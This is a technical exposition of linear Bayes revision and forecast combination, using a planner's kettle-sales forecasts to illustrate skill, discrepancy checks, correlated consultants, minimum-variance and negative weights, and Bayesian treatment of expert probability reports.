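When there is no record of past forecasts, the planner has to state the skill directly. Grinold and Kahn suggest 0.05 for a good forecaster of stock returns, 0.10 for a great one and 0.15 for a world-class one. They say a figure above 0.20 usually means a faulty backtest or insider dealing. In their example, a great source gives a "very positive" tip, which they score as 1, on a stock with a volatility of 20 per cent. The expected extra return is 0.10 × 20 × 1 = 2 per cent. If the source had no skill, the expected extra return would be zero, however positive the tip.

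These benchmarks come from markets in which competitors quickly use up any information, and they would be far too low for sales or the weather. Outside such markets, it helps to ask about things people can picture. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) cites work by Villani on how experts can often state beliefs about future observations, such as the chance of an extreme event, which an analyst can then turn into a prior. To estimate skill, the planner could ask how often the forecast and sales would both be above average or both be below average. If forecasts and sales are jointly normal and match in this way a share $p$ of the time, the skill is $\sin[\pi(p-\tfrac12)]$.

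| Skill | Forecast and sales on the same side of their means | Shift in expected kettle sales for a score of 1 | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 3 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 7 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 | 4.4 |

The planner can answer using any of the columns, and the answers should agree. Someone who expects the consultant to be on the right side three times in four, but would move the estimate by only 3 kettles after a strong forecast, is being inconsistent. The remaining standard deviation is often the most discouraging column, because a forecaster who is right two times in three still leaves 87 per cent of the original standard deviation. For bias and scale, the planner can ask what number the consultant will probably report, and what range would contain the report in two months out of three. Half the width of that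 range is roughly $\text{SD}(g)$.

### Checking forecasts against the prior

Once the forecasts arrive, the planner can compare them with the stated $E(g)$ and $\text{Var}(g)$. Wooff (2008), in *Bayes linear revision for plates*, defines the discrepancy as

$$\text{Dis}(g) = \bigl(g - E(g)\bigr)^\top\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\,\bigl(g - E(g)\bigr).$$

For a single forecast, the discrepancy is the square of the score. For $m$ forecasts, its expected value under the prior is the trace of $\text{Var}(g)^{-1}\text{Var}(g)$, which is $m$. With a generalised inverse, the expected value is the rank of $\text{Var}(g)$, the number of forecasts that are not redundant. Dividing the discrepancy by this rank gives a ratio that should be near 1.

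In the earlier example with one consultant for kettles and another for toasters, the forecasts had variances of 125 and 100 and a covariance of 40. The surprises were 10 and −4, which give a discrepancy of 1.4 against an expected 2. If the surprises had been 20 and −20, neither forecast would have looked alarming on its own, since both are within two standard deviations of their means. But the discrepancy would have been 11.2, because the planner expected the two forecasts to move together. If the forecasts are jointly normal, a discrepancy at least that large has a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Without normality, the stated moments guarantee only that the discrepancy is $c$ or more times its expected value with a probability of at most $1/c$. The ratio here is 5.6, so the probability could be as high as 18 per cent.

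The planner can tell from a large discrepancy that the forecasts and the prior fit together badly, but not why. The consultant may have made an error or changed methods, the planner may have set $\text{Var}(g)$ too low or the covariance too high, or the market may have changed. If the market has changed, the surprising forecast is especially valuable, and discarding it would be a serious mistake.

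A discrepancy near its expected value does not prove that a forecast is good. $\text{Cov}(r,g)$ does not appear in the formula, so a consultant who draws random numbers with the right mean and variance will also pass. Testing skill requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. The discrepancy can also miss contradictions between redundant forecasts. The email and the slide deck should have contained the same forecast, but reports of 110 and 112 give a discrepancy of 0.97 against an expected 1, even though the prior ruled out any difference between them. The generalised inverse ignores combinations with zero variance, so the planner has to check separately that those combinations equal their expected values.

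Wooff also divides the squared revision by the variance that the forecasts were expected to resolve. For kettles this is 8²/80 = 0.8, the same as the discrepancy of 10²/125. With many forecasts the two can differ, because a forecast can be surprising in a way that barely affects the revision to the outcomes. Wooff checks for unusually small revisions as well as large ones, since forecasts that are repeatedly very close to $E(g)$ suggest that $\text{Var}(g)$ is too high.

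Repeating the checks can help locate faults that a single value can't reveal. In Wooff's example, a chemical process run at twelve temperatures, the residuals produced surprisingly large changes in expectation at the ends of the range and surprisingly small ones in the middle, which might mean the assumptions about the errors were wrong. Averaging the discrepancy over many months would also expose the noise term missing from Hollyman and colleagues' model. For two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and two forecasts with skills of 0.6, a planner who left the term out would see discrepancies averaging 6.7 instead of 2.

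## Combining several forecasts that share information

When several consultants forecast the same quantity, the planner has to judge both how skilful each consultant is and how much each forecast repeats the others. Consultants read the same trade press and buy the same market data, so their errors tend to be correlated. The two formulas account for this correlation through the off-diagonal entries of $\text{Var}(g)$, provided the planner can estimate them. In the model of Hollyman and colleagues, the noise terms are allowed to correlate, so the matrix $N$ is no longer diagonal.

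### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose $k$ consultants each send a noisy measurement of kettle sales, $g_i = r + e_i$. Every error has mean zero and variance $s^2$, is uncorrelated with sales, and has correlation $c$ with every other error. The consultants are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight and the planner can work with their average. The average has an error variance of

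$$\frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[k s^2 + k(k-1)c s^2\bigr] = \frac{s^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)c\bigr].$$

With $n$ uncorrelated errors the variance would be $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts,

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

| Consultants | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

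Ten forecasts with $c = 0.5$ are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this above 2. Averaging reduces the part of the error unique to each consultant, but the shared part, with variance $cs^2$, remains. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, conclude that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. At $c = 0.5$, hiring a sixth consultant raises the effective number from 1.67 to 1.71.

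In the kettle example, the prior variance is 100 and each forecast has a noise variance of 25. One consultant's forecast reduces the variance to 20. With ten consultants and $c = 0.5$, the average forecast has a noise variance of 13.75, and the revised variance is 12.1. A planner who wrongly assumed that the ten errors were uncorrelated would report a revised variance of 2.4. The error in the estimate would be much smaller. If the forecasts averaged 110, this planner would expect 109.8 kettles instead of 108.8, and the true expected squared error would be 13.1, slightly above the minimum of 12.1. But a planner who used the variance of 2.4 to set spare stock would hold less than half the amount needed.

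The $c$ in the formula is the correlation between errors, which is easily confused with the correlation between forecasts. Two kettle forecasts with uncorrelated errors still have a correlation of 0.8, because both follow sales. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, say that the effective number is essentially equivalent to Robin Hogarth's older formula for the skill of an averaged forecast. The two formulas have the same algebraic form, but Hogarth's uses the correlation between forecasts. For the ten consultants this correlation is 0.9, and Hogarth's formula correctly gives their average a squared skill of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for one consultant. The ratio of these two values is 1.1, whereas the effective number is 1.8.

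Economists' forecast errors can be so correlated that averaging more than a few forecasts adds little accuracy. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which now has about 40 participants each quarter. They drew 30,000 random groups of each size and compared the errors of the group averages. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimate that the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five forecasters, compared with using one, lowers the mean squared error by 16 per cent for growth and 34 per cent for inflation. Averaging fifteen lowers it by only 18 and 39 per cent. By the formula, the whole panel of 40 is equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.7 of inflation.

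The equal-correlation model fits these data almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the forecasters are alike. Diebold and colleagues prove that the model's formula for the error of a simple average, when that error is averaged over all groups of a given size, holds for any covariance matrix if $s^2$ is the average variance and $c$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. The formula is therefore safe to use for the simple average of a randomly chosen group, but the theorem doesn't show that a simple average is the best way to combine the forecasts.

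### Where the overlap comes from

Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus noise. Opinions correlate more when experts weight the cues similarly, and less when their judgements are noisier. The correlation between the cues matters most. Two consultants who share no indicators will still give similar forecasts if one follows housing starts, the other follows furniture sales, and the two series rise and fall together. Asking the consultants which data they use is therefore not enough to show that their errors are unrelated.

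Experts may also talk to each other before they report. Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives an example with three experts whose original forecasts are 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. Suppose the expert who forecast 5 talks to both of the others, who do not talk to each other, and each expert then reports the average of the forecasts they know. The reports are 3, 3 and 4, and their average is 10/3. If the expert who forecast 1 is instead the one who talks to both of the others, the average is 8/3.

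The distortion grows with the number of people around a central expert. If ten consultants have uncorrelated errors and nine of them talk only to the tenth, the tenth consultant's original forecast gets 46 per cent of the weight in a simple average of the reports. That average is about as accurate as an average of four independent forecasts. Fernandes shows that this loss does not occur when everyone talks to the same number of people.

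He assumes that the decision maker does not know who talked to whom. A decision maker who did know would lose no information, because the reports in these examples are an invertible transformation of the original forecasts. The linear formulas undo this transformation just as they would a change of units. In the first example, the decision maker could recover the original forecasts of 1, 5 and 3 from the reports of 3, 3 and 4.

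### A vague prior gives minimum-variance combination

When the consultants differ in accuracy, the planner needs the full covariance matrix of their errors, $\Sigma = \text{Var}(e)$. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $k$ ones. The precision form of the revision then splits into two steps. First combine the forecasts with each other:

$$\hat g = v\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}g, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

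The weights in $\hat g$ add up to one, and $v$ is its error variance. Then average the result with the prior mean:

$$E_g(r) = (1-\lambda)\,E(r) + \lambda\,\hat g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(r)+v}.$$

As in the derivation by Chiani and colleagues, the prior counts as one more forecast. As the prior variance grows, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the planner's estimate approaches $\hat g$. This is the minimum-variance combination, which has the smallest error variance of any weighted average whose weights add up to one. John Bates and Clive Granger proposed it in 1969, and Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) says most forecasters regard their paper as the start of the field. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) developed a normal model for experts with dependent errors, which gives the same weights when the prior is vague.

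Many forecasters instead regress past outcomes on past forecasts, with an intercept and unrestricted weights, as Granger and Ramu Ramanathan recommended in 1984. Least squares computes $\text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}$ from sample moments, so their method is linear Bayes estimation with every input estimated from past data. Clemen notes that Robert Bordley interpreted the intercept, which is $(1-\lambda)E(r)$ in the formula above, as the decision maker's prior information.

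### Negative weights

Minimum-variance combination can give a forecast a negative weight even when that forecast is informative and unbiased. Suppose two consultants have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. The first consultant's weight is

$$w_1 = \frac{4-1.6}{1+4-2(1.6)} = 1.33,$$

so the other consultant's weight is −0.33. The combination has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better consultant alone and 2.05 for the simple average.

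These weights make sense because the less accurate consultant tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, only larger. An error of 1 by the better consultant goes with an average error of 1.6 by the other. If the less accurate forecast is 3 units higher, the likeliest explanation is that both are too high. The expected error of the better forecast, given that gap, is

$$\frac{1.6-1}{1.8}\times 3 = 1,$$

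so the planner should subtract 1 from it. The weights of 1.33 and −0.33 do exactly this. The less accurate forecast serves as a measure of the better one's error.

| Error correlation | Weight on the better forecast | Weight on the other | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.33 |

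The less accurate forecast's weight turns negative when the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 1/2. At a correlation of exactly 1/2 that forecast adds nothing, but above 1/2 it becomes useful again, and at 0.8 it is as valuable as if the errors were uncorrelated. Increasing a positive correlation always reduces the combined value of equally accurate forecasts, but with unequal ones it does so only until the correlation reaches that ratio.

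A planner needs to be very sure of the correlation to use such weights. If the true correlation is 0.5, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 have an error variance of 1.33, so ignoring the less accurate consultant would be better. Bates and Granger regarded negative weights as anomalous, and many practitioners forbid them. Forbidding them is reasonable when the correlation is estimated from a short record, but wasteful when the planner knows why the errors are related, for example because one consultant takes the other's forecast and exaggerates it.

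### Weights that add up to more than one

Calibrated forecasters can require weights that add up to more than one. Measure everything from its prior mean and let sales be the sum of three uncorrelated signals, each with variance 1: a shared signal $s$, which both consultants see, and private signals $p_1$ and $p_2$, which only one consultant sees. Each consultant reports the sum of the signals they have seen:

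$$r = s + p_1 + p_2, \qquad g_1 = s + p_1, \qquad g_2 = s + p_2.$$

Both forecasts are calibrated, since each has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 2 with sales. They have a covariance of 1 with each other, so

$$H^* = (2\;\;\;2)\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\;\;\;\tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

If both consultants forecast sales 9 units above the prior mean, the planner should expect sales 12 units above it. The revised variance is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the simple average and 1 for either forecast alone. The simple average gives the shared signal full weight but each private signal only half weight. Adding the forecasts would give the private signals full weight but count the shared signal twice. Weighting each forecast by 2/3 is the best compromise for a planner who sees only the forecasts and not the separate signals.

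Forecasting researchers call these partial-information models because they attribute disagreement between forecasters to different information rather than to noise. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters: Inefficiency of Central Tendency* studies how to combine calibrated predictions. In this example, the average has a covariance of 2 with sales but a variance of 1.5, so the best correction multiplies it by 4/3. More generally, the average of two calibrated forecasts with the same variance is too close to the prior mean unless the forecasts are identical.

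Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, pictures an estimate based on less information as the orthogonal projection of an estimate based on more. In the example, the arrow for sales has length 1.73 and each forecast's arrow has length 1.41. The two forecasts point 60 degrees apart, so their average has length only 1.22. But a projection can't be longer than the original, so a person with more information than either consultant should normally have a longer arrow than both. The planner's revised mean, at 1.63, is longer than both forecasts. Neyman's treatment of robust aggregation includes suggested factors for this kind of stretching, called extremization, which depend on the number of experts.

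Medical tests illustrate the difference between forecasts that repeat the same information and forecasts that each contain part of it. Neyman imagines two tests that tend to give false positives together, so a doctor who treats them as independent will overreact to two positive results. He also imagines two tests that complement each other because they detect different subtypes of the disease.

The planner can't tell which case applies from the correlation of the raw errors alone. In the three-signal example, the consultants' errors are $p_2$ and $p_1$, which are uncorrelated and equally large, so minimum-variance combination gives the simple average. This method doesn't find the better answer because it requires the weights to sum to one and assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome, an assumption that is false for calibrated forecasts.

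The calculation is correct once the forecasts are rescaled into noisy measurements. Each consultant's forecast times 1.5 equals sales plus an error that is uncorrelated with sales, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.5. The formula for the effective number then gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the two consultants are as informative as four independent ones. This is possible despite the shared signal because each consultant knows something the other doesn't.

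### When the covariances come from data

These weights are best only if the covariances are right, and a planner who estimates them from past errors may do worse than one who ignores them. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested this on forecasts of American gross national product (GNP) from four econometric models: Wharton, Chase, DRI and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The forecasts were of nominal and real growth one to four quarters ahead, covering 1971 to 1982. For each quarter, they estimated the error covariances from the previous 20 quarters, combined the forecasts and compared the result with actual growth.

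The four models made almost the same errors. All 48 pairwise correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96, so together the models gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaged across the eight combinations of variable and horizon, the simple average had a mean squared error 17.6 per cent lower than the estimated minimum-variance weights. Setting all the correlations to zero, although they were obviously high, lowered the error by 17.4 per cent relative to the same weights. Even relying on whichever model had been worst in the previous quarter lowered it by 10.6 per cent. Unrestricted regression with an intercept did about as badly as the minimum-variance weights.

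In one extreme case, covariances estimated from only five quarters gave four growth forecasts weights ranging from −2.36 to 3.36. The forecasts ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 per cent, but the combined forecast was −9.0 per cent. The outcome was 6.8 per cent, and the simple average of the forecasts would have been 6.7 per cent.

Estimation error can explain most of the result. Suppose the forecasters really are interchangeable, so that equal weights are best. Estimating minimum-variance weights amounts to regressing one forecaster's past errors on the $k-1$ differences between that forecaster and the others. If the errors are normal, a standard result for regression implies that weights fitted to $T$ periods raise the expected squared error of the next forecast by a fraction

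$$\frac{k-1}{T-k}.$$

With four models and 20 quarters, sampling error in the estimated weights alone would increase the forecast error by 3/16, or 19 per cent. The observed increase was close to this: the simple average's error was 17.6 per cent smaller, so the error with estimated weights was about 21 per cent larger. With ten forecasters and 20 quarters, sampling error would increase the forecast error by 90 per cent.

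High correlations also make the weights unstable, as they did for the two nearly identical kettle forecasts. For two equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the weight estimated from 20 periods has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so negative weights are not unusual. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, found this instability in simulations and nominal GNP forecasts, and recommended the simple average in practice. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, also treat unstable weights as an important reason elaborate combinations perform poorly.

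Equal weights minimise the error variance only when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum, a condition that Diebold and colleagues credit to Elliott and Liao. If two consultants have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, the simple average has an error variance of 1.25, and the best weights reduce it to 0.8. A record of ten periods would then be enough to make estimating the weights worthwhile. In the GNP data, DRI alone had a lower mean squared error than the simple average in six of the eight cases, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) compared five ways of estimating weights, two of which beat the simple average. Clemen takes their results as support for ignoring correlations when computing the weights, since each forecaster's accuracy is much easier to estimate than the overlap between forecasters.

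More recent methods have beaten equal weights by restricting how the data can set the weights. Luo and colleagues let the weights change over time and favour models whose forecasts differ from the rest. Their method was more accurate than equal weighting for monthly oil prices and for quarterly American inflation and growth. Their weights can't be negative and must add up to one. These constraints rule out extreme results like the forecast of −9.0, but they also rule out the more extreme combined forecast that is appropriate when calibrated forecasters have private information.

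### What the prior adds

A prior for the outcome pulls the combined forecast towards $E(r)$, so an error of 10 units in $\hat g$ moves the revised mean by only $10\lambda$. If the forecasts are weak and their combination has a skill of 0.3, $\lambda$ is 0.09 and bad weights do little harm. With accurate forecasts, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the prior gives little protection. A planner with a prior mean of 5 per cent growth and a $\lambda$ of 0.8 would have revised the forecast of −9.0 to −6.2.

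A short record also makes $\lambda$ too large. When weights are fitted to four forecasters over 20 periods, the combination's error variance is about 15 per cent below $v$ on the data used for fitting but about 19 per cent above $v$ on new data. The planner therefore trusts the combination most when its weights most closely fit chance errors in the record.

A prior for the covariances is a better defence. Clemen and Winkler's prior assumed that all four models had the same error variance and that every pair had an error correlation of 0.7. They averaged the inverse of this prior covariance matrix with the inverse of the estimated one, giving the prior as much weight as $a$ quarters of data. Because the prior is the same for every model, a larger $a$ moves the models' weights towards equality. The table gives mean squared errors for five of the eight cases.

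| GNP growth | Estimated weights | $a = 4$ | $a = 20$ | $a = 100$ | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 1 quarter ahead | 25.3 | 21.6 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| Nominal, 3 quarters ahead | 42.2 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| Nominal, 4 quarters ahead | 76.5 | 60.6 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
| Real, 1 quarter ahead | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Real, 4 quarters ahead | 31.0 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 22.3 |

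Even a prior given the weight of four quarters of data removes much of the damage. Heavier priors usually do better, but for nominal growth three quarters ahead the lightest prior beats both extremes, so the record contained some useful information about how the models differ. Every test of this kind has few observations, because at most 20 of the 46 quarters go into each estimate before the first comparison.

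Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, shrink the weights directly instead of the covariance matrix. They move the least-squares weights toward equal weights, and the data determine how far. In their example, which also used American GNP forecasts, heavy shrinkage was best.

The success of simple averages is therefore compatible with the linear Bayes formulas. A planner who has no reason to distinguish between the consultants should state equal variances and equal covariances, and the formulas then give equal weights. The simple average omits the final step of comparing the average with the prior. The planner can treat the average as a single forecast and run the regression used to check calibration, which requires estimating one slope instead of $k$ weights. The slope will be below 1 if the consultants mostly add noise, and it can be above 1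 if each knows something different.

The planner doesn't need a precise value of the error correlation $c$ to get a good revised mean. If the ten kettle consultants' forecasts average 110, raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the revised mean only from 109.2 to 108.5, but it raises the revised variance from 8.5 to 15.4. A planner deciding how much spare stock to hold should therefore put more effort into judging how correlated the consultants' errors are than into ranking the consultants.

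## Treating expert opinion as evidence

Linear Bayes estimation treats a consultant's forecast as an observation whose value was uncertain until it arrived. Statisticians who study expert opinion do the same, though the experts they consider usually report probabilities. Suppose the planner wants to know whether a large retail chain will stock the new kettle, and a consultant puts the probability at 0.9. How much the planner should revise their own probability depends on the probabilities the consultant tends to report for deals that go through and for deals that fall through.

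Peter Morris wrote in a 1974 paper on the use of experts that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information" (quoted in Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*). *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) calls procedures built on this idea supra-Bayesian. In these procedures, the decision maker uses Bayes' rule to combine the experts' reports with a prior, and so needs beliefs about what the experts will say. The main alternative is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

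The supra-Bayesian approach usually assumes that experts report honestly. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) contrasts this approach with game theory, where experts choose their messages to influence what the decision maker does. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the expert knows the truth exactly but wants a different action from the one the decision maker would choose. In equilibrium, the decision maker learns only which of a few intervals contains the truth, and there is always another equilibrium in which the decision maker learns nothing.

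The linear formulas correct for a known bias, but if a consultant who always adds 5 units learns of the correction and starts adding 10, the planner's prior is out of date and the formulas still subtract only 5. The methods below therefore suit consultants who have little to gain from the planner's decision.

### What the planner has to specify

Morris's second paper, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), deals with an expert who reports a whole probability density for a continuous quantity. If the expert is calibrated in Morris's sense, the planner should multiply the expert's density by their own prior density and rescale the product to integrate to 1. The planner has to specify a full prior density and judge the expert's calibration.

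For kettle sales, multiplying a normal prior with mean 100 and variance 100 by an expert's normal density with mean 110 and variance 25 gives a normal density with mean 108 and variance 20. Linear Bayes gives the same mean and variance when the expert's forecast is treated as a noisy measurement. Multiplying the densities would count the prior twice if the expert had already used it. An expert who started from the planner's prior and reports a mean of 110 and a variance of 20 has already done the revision, so the planner should adopt that density. Multiplying it by the prior again would give a mean of 108.3 and a variance of 16.7.

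Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, add the possibility that experts misstate their own beliefs. One of them assessed the likely cause of another's death, giving 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to other diseases and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These add up to 0.95 instead of 1. Lindley and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability $q$ that an expert states from the coherent probability $\pi$ that the expert would state without such slips. An investigator, who plays the planner's part, specifies three distributions:

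- the investigator's prior for the event
- the distribution of $\pi$ if the event will happen, and if it won't, which describes the expert's knowledge
- the distribution of $q$ given $\pi$, which describes how accurately the expert reports it.

An expert's stated probability $q$ can be converted to log odds, $\ln[q/(1-q)]$, which are zero at a probability of 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Log odds can therefore be given a normal distribution, and it is more reasonable to assume that the expert's error has the same variance everywhere on this scale than on the probability scale.

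In their worked example, the event has a prior probability of 0.5. The investigator expects the expert's coherent log odds to be 1 if the event will happen and −1 if it won't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Misstatement adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The stated log odds then have a variance of 1.25 around either mean, and Bayes' theorem multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{1+0.25} = 1.6.$$

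The investigator revises the expert's stated probability of 0.67 to 0.75, and 0.82 to 0.92. The revised probabilities are higher because, under these assumptions, the expert's reports are too cautious. If the investigator only wanted to estimate the expert's own coherent probability, 0.67 would fall to 0.66. The revision therefore depends on whether the investigator is estimating the expert's opinion or the probability of the event.

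Reports of whole distributions are harder to model. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (Masuda and Irie, 2024) cites Mike West's 1988 paper on modelling expert opinion among the foundations of the subject. An expert who divides next month's sales into ten bands reports nine free probabilities, since the tenth follows from the rest. A full Bayesian update requires a joint distribution for those nine numbers and the outcome. Five such experts report 45 numbers, and the planner has to specify how they all depend on one another.

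### A rule that needs only expected reports

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider a planner who has specified only a prior probability $p$ for an event and an expected report $\mu_i$ for each expert, with no distribution for the reports. The planner wants a formula, $p^*(q_1,\dots,q_k)$, that turns the reports into a revised probability.

Today's probability has to equal the average of the revised probabilities that the planner might hold later. Genest and Schervish require this to be true for every distribution of the reports that has the stated means, because the planner hasn't ruled any of them out. They prove that the formula must then be

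$$p^*(q_1,\dots,q_k) = p + \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\,(q_i - \mu_i),$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is a constant.

A proof for one expert needs only very simple distributions. If the expert is certain to report $\mu$, the condition gives $p^*(\mu) = p$. Now suppose that the expert will report either $a$, which is below $\mu$, or $b$, which is above it. For the mean to be $\mu$, the probabilities of the two reports must be $(b-\mu)/(b-a)$ and $(\mu-a)/(b-a)$. Setting the average revised probability equal to $p$ and rearranging gives

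$$\frac{p^*(b)-p}{b-\mu} = \frac{p^*(a)-p}{a-\mu}.$$

The left side is the slope of the line from $(\mu, p)$ to the point for $b$, and the right side is the slope to the point for $a$. Since $a$ and $b$ can be any reports on either side of $\mu$, every slope must equal the same constant, $\lambda$.

With several experts, the same argument shows that $p^*$ is linear along every line through $\mu = (\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k)$. To show that it is linear in all the reports together, take three equally likely sets of reports, $\mu+u$, $\mu+v$ and $\mu-u-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are small vectors. Their mean is $\mu$, so the three changes in probability must add to zero. Since $p^*$ is linear along each line, the change at $\mu-u-v$ is the negative of the change at $\mu+u+v$. The change at $\mu+u+v$ is therefore the sum of the changes at $\mu+u$ and $\mu+v$, which makes $p^*$ linear in all the reports together.

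The constants have limits because the answer must be between 0 and 1 for every possible report. Checking reports of 0 and 1 from a single expert gives

$$-\min\left(\frac{p}{1-\mu},\,\frac{1-p}{\mu}\right) \le \lambda \le \min\left(\frac{p}{\mu},\,\frac{1-p}{1-\mu}\right).$$

If the planner's prior is 0.3 and the expected report is 0.4, $\lambda$ must be between −0.5 and 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a report of 0.9 raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6. For several experts with positive weights, the limits are $\sum\lambda_i\mu_i \le p$ and $\sum\lambda_i(1-\mu_i) \le 1-p$. Adding these inequalities shows that the weights can sum to at most 1.

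The theorem doesn't determine the value of $\lambda$. Masuda and Irie describe a helpful interpretation from West and Crosse (1992). For one expert, $\lambda$ is how much higher the planner's probability is after a report of 1 than after a report of 0. In the example these probabilities are 0.66 and 0.06, so $\lambda$ is 0.6. A planner can therefore set the weight by imagining that the consultant is completely certain, first that the chain will stock the kettle and then that it won't.

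To compare the theorem with linear Bayes estimation, let the outcome $r$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that $E(r)$ is the event's probability.

| | Genest and Schervish | Linear Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | $p$ | $E(r) = p$ |
| Surprise | $q_i - \mu_i$ | $g_i - E(g_i)$ |
| Weights | Constants $\lambda_i$, chosen within limits | $\text{Cov}(r,g)\,\text{Var}(g)^{-1}$ |
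| Reason for linearity | The rule must suit every distribution with the stated means | The planner looks for the best linear estimate |
| Possible answers | Always between 0 and 1 | Can be below 0 or above 1 |

The two formulas look the same, but in the theorem the planner chooses the weights directly. Any covariances added later must satisfy $\text{Cov}(g,r) = \text{Var}(g)\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the column of weights.

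Requiring one rule for every possible distribution is very demanding. A planner who believes two experts' reports are independent could also use a rule with the extra term $c(q_1-\mu_1)(q_2-\mu_2)$, because that term averages to zero when the reports are independent. Masuda and Irie note that assuming independence changes the condition and leads to a different rule.

They also conclude that an expert's weight stays the same when the planner consults more experts, whatever the joint distribution of the reports. This can't be right if the reports are copies of each other. Suppose the prior and both expected reports are 0.5, each weight is 0.5, and the planner knows that the two reports will be identical. A first report of 0.9 would raise the probability to 0.7, and the second would raise it to 0.9. But after hearing the first report, the planner already knew the second, so the second shouldn't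 change the probability. Linear Bayes weights avoid this problem because they depend on which other forecasts the planner has.

### Two reports of 0.9

Covariances cause a different problem when the outcome is an event. Suppose the planner's probability that the chain will stock the kettle is 0.5, and the planner asks two consultants for theirs. Each will report 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with probabilities 0.3125, 0.375 and 0.3125. The planner would adopt either consultant's report if it were the only one, so a report of 0.9 means that the event happens nine times in ten. The reports are also conditionally independent, so once the planner knows whether the chain will stock the kettle, one report provides no further information about the other.

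Each report has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.625 × 0.4² = 0.1. Because the reports are calibrated, their covariance with the event is also 0.1. A consultant's report averages 0.7 if the event will happen and 0.3 if it won't. These averages are 0.2 above and below the overall mean, so the covariance between the two reports is 0.2² = 0.04. The linear Bayes weights are

$$(0.1\;\;\;0.1)\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.04\\ 0.04 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (0.714\;\;\;0.714).$$

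If both consultants report 0.9, the revised expectation is 0.5 + 0.714 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.07, which can't be a probability.

The full Bayesian calculation starts with even odds. A report of 0.9 is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so two such reports raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 81/82 = 0.988.

| Reports, in either order | Chance of these reports | Linear Bayes | Full Bayes |
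|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.160 | 1.071 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.160 | −0.071 | 0.012 |

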